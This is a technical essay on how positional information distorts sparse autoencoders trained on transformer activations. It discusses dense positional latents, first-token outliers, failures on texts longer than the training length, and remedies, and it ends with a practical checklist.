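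Others explain the bias without any special coordinate. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the causal mask. In a stack of $H$ layers that average evenly over all earlier tokens, with no residual connection, the influence of a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through the prompt is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

where 1 is an even share. With three layers, a token 1% into the prompt has 10.6 times an even share, and one in the middle has 0.24. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add the residual connections and position encodings, and find that the competing effects often produce a U-shaped curve with the lowest influence in the middle.

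*Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces the bias to training instead. Models trained on tasks requiring recall over a long span favoured the beginning, models trained to recall recent items favoured the end, and models trained on both showed the U-shaped bias. These accounts explain why a model would acquire the bias, while Yu and colleagues study which activations carry it in a trained model, so both could be right.

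Reducing the bias doesn't show what caused it either. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) rescales the position encoding by a different factor in each layer, without editing the residual stream. It reports a gain of 11.2% for Vicuna on the retrieval task, about the same as Yu and colleagues got by changing one coordinate. Newer models also show less position bias. Yu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 does almost perfectly on retrieval tasks of this kind, so repeating their experiments on current models would require harder tasks.

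## Keeping position from distorting a sparse autoencoder

Most people who train an SAE want to find topics, word meanings or behaviours, but the SAE learns to reconstruct the whole activation, including any positional component. Position can therefore use up latents, make an SAE fail on longer texts and blur the meaning of latents that seem to be about content.

### What positional latents cost

The fifty or so positional latents in GPT-2's input SAE make up only 0.2% of the dictionary but a larger share of the active latents. A latent that covers 16 of 128 positions fires on 12.5% of tokens, so it counts as dense. Eight such latents covering adjacent bands add only 1 to L0, because one of them is active on each token. If the bands overlap so that five are active on every token, they make up a tenth of an L0 of 50.

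Positional latents make up a larger share of L0 where L0 is small. This SAE belongs to a public set with one SAE for each layer. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the release notes for the set, gives an average L0 of 12 at the input and 71 at layer 9. If each of the fifty positional latents covered 16 positions, they would add 50 × 0.125 = 6.25 to L0, about half of the total at the input. The true figure is uncertain because the latents for the first few indices are narrower and others may be wider.

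How much a positional latent harms the other latents depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. If the SAE penalizes the sum of the activations, a positional latent adds to the penalty but doesn't directly displace other latents. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ latents with the largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so each positional latent among the $k$ displaces another latent.

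*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) examines the densest latents in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The top two were always the same. One fires more strongly towards the end of the text and is active on about 40% of tokens, and the other fires more strongly towards the beginning and is active on about 35%. The third responds to the first token but is active on about 30%. Together the three add about 1 to L0, or 3% of the budget if $k$ is 32, so they take few slots from other latents in this case. Gao and colleagues suspect that the two gradual latents would fire on more tokens if TopK didn't cut off their weak activations. If so, some of the positional signal on those tokens ends up in the reconstruction error.

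Whether a positional latent counts as dense also depends on the length of the texts. In texts of 1,024 tokens, a latent that fires on a band of 16 positions is active on only 1.6% of tokens. This matters because researchers often try to keep dense latents out of their SAEs. The release notes call dense latents generally uninterpretable, although they "help with your reconstruction immensely". For *Llama Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) aimed to keep the share of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2% of the dictionary. Fifty positional latents would easily pass such a check, but deleting every dense latent would also remove GPT-2's wider bands.

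### Opposite pairs and retraining

Sun and colleagues retrained sparse autoencoders on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B after removing the subspace of the dense latents, and hardly any dense latents came back. As a control, they removed the subspace of equally many non-dense latents instead, and dense latents developed again. They got the same result with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which settled within about 100,000 steps.

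To find opposite pairs among the dense latents, Sun and colleagues gave each latent a score. Write $m_i$ for a latent's row in the encoder and $d_i$ for its direction in the decoder. The score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(m_i, m_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If latent $j$ is the opposite of latent $i$, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found none. Most of the densest latents scored above 0.9, and the pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

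One reason for such pairs is that a latent's strength can't be negative. Suppose one coordinate of the stream rises evenly from −3 at the start of a text to 3 at the end. A pair can represent it with one latent for the negative half and one for the positive half, with an average total strength of 1.5. A single latent could also represent it, with strengths from 0 to 6 and a constant of −3 in the decoder, but its average strength would be 3. Both add about 1 to L0, but the pair has a lower penalty on the sum of strengths. That penalty doesn't explain the pairs in TopK SAEs, which don't use it.

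Gao and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their SAEs, the first-token latent has an opposite partner that looks uninterpretable. The first-token latent activates at about 14.7 on the first token and at much smaller values on other tokens, which they think come from interference. These small values would add some of the first token's direction to tokens where it doesn't belong, and the partner could subtract it. They call this a failure of optimization. Such a pair would use two active latents on a token and contribute almost nothing.

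Retraining doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because removing the subspace removes the pair in either case. Comparing when the two latents fire would help. If they fire on different tokens, they probably represent the two halves of one coordinate. If they often fire on the same token, they are cancelling each other.

Many dense latents have nothing to do with position. In layer 25, where Sun and colleagues did the retraining, about 40% of the dense latents lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on the next-token prediction, and some of these regulate the prediction's confidence. Another 20% promote or suppress tokens starting with a certain letter. In other layers, dense latents distinguish content words from function words or seem to track the current topic. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. Their retraining experiment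 therefore provides little evidence about positional latents in particular. A researcher who removes the whole dense subspace to get rid of position would also lose a lot of other information.

### The first token

The first token causes a separate problem because its vector is so long. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 Small it is more than ten times as long as the others. If its squared length were 100 times that of an ordinary token, it would account for 61% of the total squared length in a text of 64 tokens (100/163) and 9% in a text of 1,024. An SAE that minimises squared error on short texts can therefore greatly reduce its loss by reconstructing this one token.

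In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on ten models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction, because of a few extreme vectors. One latent pointing along this direction would be enough to reconstruct it. Several latents that point only partly along it can do the same if their other components cancel, and the TopK loss is the same for both solutions. Each training run therefore learns a different set of between 38 and 106 latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, there are 62, which fire almost only on the BOS token, and only 3% of them recur in another training run.

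These latents also look very important, because ablating one breaks the cancellation among the others and can raise the model's loss a lot. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by the effect of ablation, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second training run. A researcher who selects latents by this ranking would mostly be studying latents specific to one run.

The usual quality score also becomes misleading. Suppose the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. If the SAE leaves a share $U$ of the total variance unexplained, then the unexplained share of everything else is

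$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U}{1-w}$$

In GPT-2, $w$ is 0.97 and the SAE explains 99.6% of the total variance, but it leaves about 14% of the variance not counted in $w$ unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explains 99.96% of the total variance leaves 33% of the variance not counted in $w$ unexplained.

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token from the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowers the share of the dominant direction from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7%, so the extreme vectors must also occur at other positions. He and colleagues excluded the activations of both the begin-of-text and end-of-text tokens, which fits the result for Llama.

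An SAE trained this way may reconstruct the first token poorly. Gao and colleagues found that replacing the first token's vector with a reconstruction harms the model's predictions more than expected from the small relative error, probably because later tokens attend to it. Anyone who inserts the SAE's output into the model should therefore keep the original vector at index 0. In models without a BOS token, the first token is an ordinary word, so dropping it also removes some content from the training data.

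Gao and colleagues instead rescale every vector to length 1, so the first token counts as much as any other, but the SAE then loses any information in the lengths. Another option is to add a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths to a TopK SAE. In GPT-2, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recur between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. It didn't reduce the crowding, since the number of latents that partly overlap the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307, but most of these latents now recurred between runs.

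### Texts longer than the training texts

Beyond the 128 tokens of its training texts, the GPT-2 SAE with the fifty bands reconstructs so poorly that a random vector of similar norm would be closer to the original. The problem wasn't visible in the published figures because they also came from texts of 128 tokens. According to the release notes, GPT-2's loss is 3.3 normally and between 3.32 and 3.57 with the reconstructions of one layer inserted. Researchers who ran the SAEs on longer texts got much worse results and could reproduce the published ones only by cutting the texts to 128 tokens.

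At the input layer, the SAE has no latents for the position vectors beyond index 127, so it can't reconstruct them. Its existing bands become active again at later indices, and their combination often looks like a much earlier position. This is expected because GPT-2's helix keeps winding past index 127 and comes back to similar vectors.

The content latents' activations for a given token are also stable up to index 127 and noisy afterwards, and some latents fire on tokens that they normally ignore. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" also fires on the word fragment "leep" late in a text. At the input layer, a latent's input is the sum of a token part, a position part and a constant, and training keeps a content latent's position part near zero only at the indices used in training. Suppose the token part is 5 for an arrow and 1 for "leep", and the constant is −3. With a position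 part of zero, the latent's activation is 2 on the arrow and 0 on "leep". If the position vector at index 700 adds 2.5, the activation on "leep" rises to 0.5.

The two researchers who studied this SAE report that SAEs trained on Pythia, a rotary model, don't seem to fail in this way. But the Pythia SAEs were also trained on texts of varying lengths, which could explain the difference. Llama Scope provides better evidence. He and colleagues trained its SAEs on documents cut to 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction loss was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The deterioration levelled off towards the end. The long documents came from a different collection than the training texts, so the 12% may partly reflect different content. Even so, the deterioration is small compared with GPT-2's.

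*AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that its SAE's reconstruction quality varies by less than 5% across positions. The SAE was trained on 1,024-token texts and tested only within that length, so the result doesn't cover longer texts.

It is less clear that GPT-2's position table explains the failure in later layers. The residual stream is about ten times larger there than at the input, so the position vectors are only a small part of the SAE's input. An encoder that must distinguish thousands of overlapping directions may also respond badly to any unfamiliar input. Training two SAEs on the same late layer, one on short texts and one on long texts, would show how much of the error comes from text length, but not which part of the input causes it.

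Rotary models have a milder version of the problem that doesn't come from a position table. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions the activations at each index occupy and found that the number rises steadily through the text. They point out that the usual training objective treats every token alike, as if the number of active concepts didn't depend on the index. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct and suspect that these tokens contain more features. A TopK SAE must use the same number of latents for every token, so its error grows through the text. He and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training, which lets L0 grow instead. An SAE evaluated on short texts will therefore look better than it is on long ones.

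The obvious remedy is to train on longer texts. The two researchers suggest that for GPT-2 it might be enough to fine-tune the SAE on a small number of them, but they didn't try it. At 16 positions per latent, covering GPT-2's 1,024 positions would take only 64 latents instead of 8, and would still add only 1 to L0. The main difficulty is the data. Late positions occur only in long documents, so an SAE may learn the style of long documents together with their positions. Tokens from the same document are also alike, which is why He and colleagues mixed activations from many documents before each training step.

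### Latents that mix token and position

Content latents can also respond to position, even in texts no longer than the training texts. Such mixed latents are rare in GPT-2's input SAE but more likely in later layers. If a latent fires on a certain word only near the start of a text, a researcher who reads a few examples would describe it by the word and miss its dependence on position.

The share $R$ of a latent's variance that distance explains helps to rank counters. It can also show whether a latent mixes position with content, if the distance is taken to be the token's index. A latent that depends only on content has $R = 0$, and one that depends only on position has $R = 1$. If $R$ is close to 0 or 1 for every latent, the SAE seems to separate position from content. Values in between indicate a mixture.

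This test can miss the very latents it is meant to find. Suppose a latent has strength 1 when the token is one of certain words and the index is in a certain range, and 0 otherwise. Let the words make up a share $q$ of all tokens and the range a share $r$ of all positions. If the words are equally common everywhere, the variance of the means is $q^2 r(1-r)$ and the total variance is $qr(1-qr)$, so

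$$R = \frac{q(1-r)}{1-qr}$$

| Share of tokens, $q$ | Share of positions, $r$ | Variance explained by position |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 47% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 12.5% | 0.9% |

All four latents fire only in the first 16 of 128 positions. The one for rare words scores below 1%, so it would be mistaken for a pure content latent. Recalculating the score using only the words on which the latent fires most would correct this, because $q$ is 100% within those words and the score is therefore 100% too.

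A nonzero score doesn't prove that a latent mixes content with position. A latent that detects titles also scores above 0 unless the excerpts start at random places in their documents. In GPT-2, one can test for mixing by running the same text with every position index shifted by 50 and comparing the latent's activations, since the shift changes only the position vectors. This test doesn't work on a rotary model, because the shift leaves its activations unchanged.

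*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* provides some evidence that position affects SAE activations throughout GPT-2 Small. The study trained a TopK SAE on each of the 12 layers and averaged the activations of all latents at each token position. With the first token excluded, the average rises and falls about twice over the length of the text, and about four times in layers 1 to 3. These waves disappeared when the author set the position embeddings to zero or shuffled them. Both changes also made the model's predictions worse, but the results still suggest that the position embeddings cause the waves.

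We can't tell from an average over all latents whether the waves come from a few positional latents or from content latents that respond slightly to position. The author suggests that positional latents in the early layers double the frequency by splitting the dictionary into two groups in different subspaces, but calls this speculative. A simpler possible explanation is that some latents form opposite pairs. If one latent has strength $\text{ReLU}(\cos\varphi)$ and its partner $\text{ReLU}(-\cos\varphi)$, their sum is $|\cos\varphi|$, which peaks twice per turn of the helix instead of once. This explanation is also untested.

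### Subtracting position before training

One can also remove the positional component before the SAE sees the activations. With the overall mean $\mu$ and the position means $\text{pos}_n$, the SAE receives

$$x'_n = x_n - \mu - \text{pos}_n$$

and one adds $\mu + \text{pos}_n$ back to its output. At GPT-2's input, this removes the position vectors exactly, and only the token part remains. In a model with a BOS token, the subtraction leaves exactly zero at index 0, so the extreme vector disappears. In later layers it removes only the average effect of position.

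No published study seems to have trained SAEs this way, but two have tested something similar. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts a single overall mean, $\mu$, from the activations. A large mean shifts the input of latent $i$ by $m_i \cdot \mu$ on every token, and for some latents the shift is so negative that they never fire and stop learning. In the protein language model ESM3, about 75% of the latents were dead by the end of ordinary training, and about 25% were dead when training included an extra loss term meant to revive them. With the mean subtracted, the share of dead latents stayed near zero. By the same algebra, subtracting $\text{pos}_n$ would remove the shift $m_i \cdot \text{pos}_n$, which varies with the index and can make a content latent fire in the wrong places.

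Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained an SAE on the rest, and added the direction back to its output. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in other runs, compared with 4% to 39.5% before. At the same $k$, inserting the SAE damaged the model up to 44% less. The error on the rest of the activation fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction dominates almost completely, but only by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested.

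Removing a direction from the SAE's input also removes any content that lies along it. The model still gets this content, because the direction is added back at the end, but no latent can explain it. Song and Zhong found that position and context means barely overlap in GPT-2, so removing its whole positional subspace would probably be fairly safe. The means overlap more in Llama 2.

Subtracting the mean activation at each index keeps all differences between texts at that index, but it can introduce a spurious signal. Suppose 80% of the training texts begin with a title. The means at the first few indices then contain 80% of the average title signal. When a text has no title, the subtraction leaves −80% of that signal in its activations, and the SAE may learn a latent for missing titles. One also has to compute a mean for every index one wants to analyse.

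### Giving position its own part of the dictionary

Instead of fixing the positional part in advance, one can let the SAE learn it. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) does this for token identity. These SAEs have a table with one vector per vocabulary entry and add the current token's vector to the reconstruction, so that the latents don't have to represent the token itself. On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they reach the same reconstruction quality as other SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. The equivalent for position would be

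$$\hat{x}_n = b + P_n + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $P_n$ is a learned vector for index $n$ that doesn't count towards L0. The gain would probably be smaller than for tokens, at least in GPT-2's layer 8, where the three densest position-related latents add only about 1 to L0.

The table makes the SAE less likely to learn positional latents. But the encoder still receives the full activation, so the SAE can learn them anyway, and its content latents can respond to position. Like GPT-2's position embedding table, it has no entries past the length of the longest training text. It is also indexed from the start of the text, so tracking distance from the last line break would need a second table.

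Another option, which takes much less compute, is to train an ordinary SAE, identify the positional latents afterwards and leave them out of the analysis. Delisle and Tan did the equivalent for the latents along the dominant direction, and excluding these from the importance ranking made the top latents as reproducible as retraining did. This doesn't free any active latents or fix mixed ones, but it doesn't destroy anything either.

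### SAEs built for sequences

Several recent SAEs use the order of the tokens during training, including the one introduced in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes this method as dividing the latents into a high-level and a low-level group and adding a loss that makes the high-level latents behave similarly on neighbouring tokens. The resulting latents change more smoothly. In a sequence made of four unrelated texts, different latents switched on and off at the boundaries, although some continued to fire in later texts.

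Whether this loss would push position out of the high-level latents depends on which tokens it compares. The loss is contrastive, so it rewards the SAE for making a token's latents more similar to its neighbour's than to those of other tokens in the batch. If the other tokens come from random indices, a latent for positions 40 to 55 helps to recognise the neighbour, and the loss rewards it. Taking them from the same index in other texts would remove this advantage, so it would be an easy way to discourage positional latents in the high-level group, but nobody seems to have tested it.

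Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part at right angles to it, and apply sparsity only to the new part. They report that the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. A token's index from the start is easy to predict from earlier tokens, so most of it should fall into the predictable part and stay out of the sparse latents. The predictable part also contains the topic and other slowly changing content, so the method wouldn't isolate position. A count that resets at each line break is harder to predict and might stay in the new part.

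*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that latent activations from earlier tokens help to reconstruct later ones, and that activations from shuffled documents don't. This supports using context, but it isn't evidence about position, because the benefit could come from any information that persists, such as the topic.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that Temporal SAEs still learn to reconstruct each token's state. That state includes a positional component, so some part of the SAE must represent it. Sequence methods can at best change which latents do so. They may also blur features that last for only one token, because they reward smoothness. None of these papers reports the number of positional latents before and after applying its method, so there is no direct evidence that the methods help with position.

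### A short checklist

- Train on texts at least as long as the ones to analyse, and start the excerpts at random places in their documents.
- Plot the reconstruction error and L0 against the index, and continue the plot past the training length.
- Measure how much variance lies along the largest direction, with and without the first token. If dropping the token solves the problem, drop it and keep its original vector whenever the SAE runs inside the model. If not, remove the direction before training and add it back afterwards.
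- Calculate the share of each latent's variance that position explains, and repeat this within the words on which the latent fires most.
- Label the positional latents and leave them out of importance rankings, but don't delete dense latents just because they are dense.
- For opposite pairs, check whether the two latents fire on the same tokens.
- Before subtracting position means, check on random tokens that they reflect position and not titles or openings.
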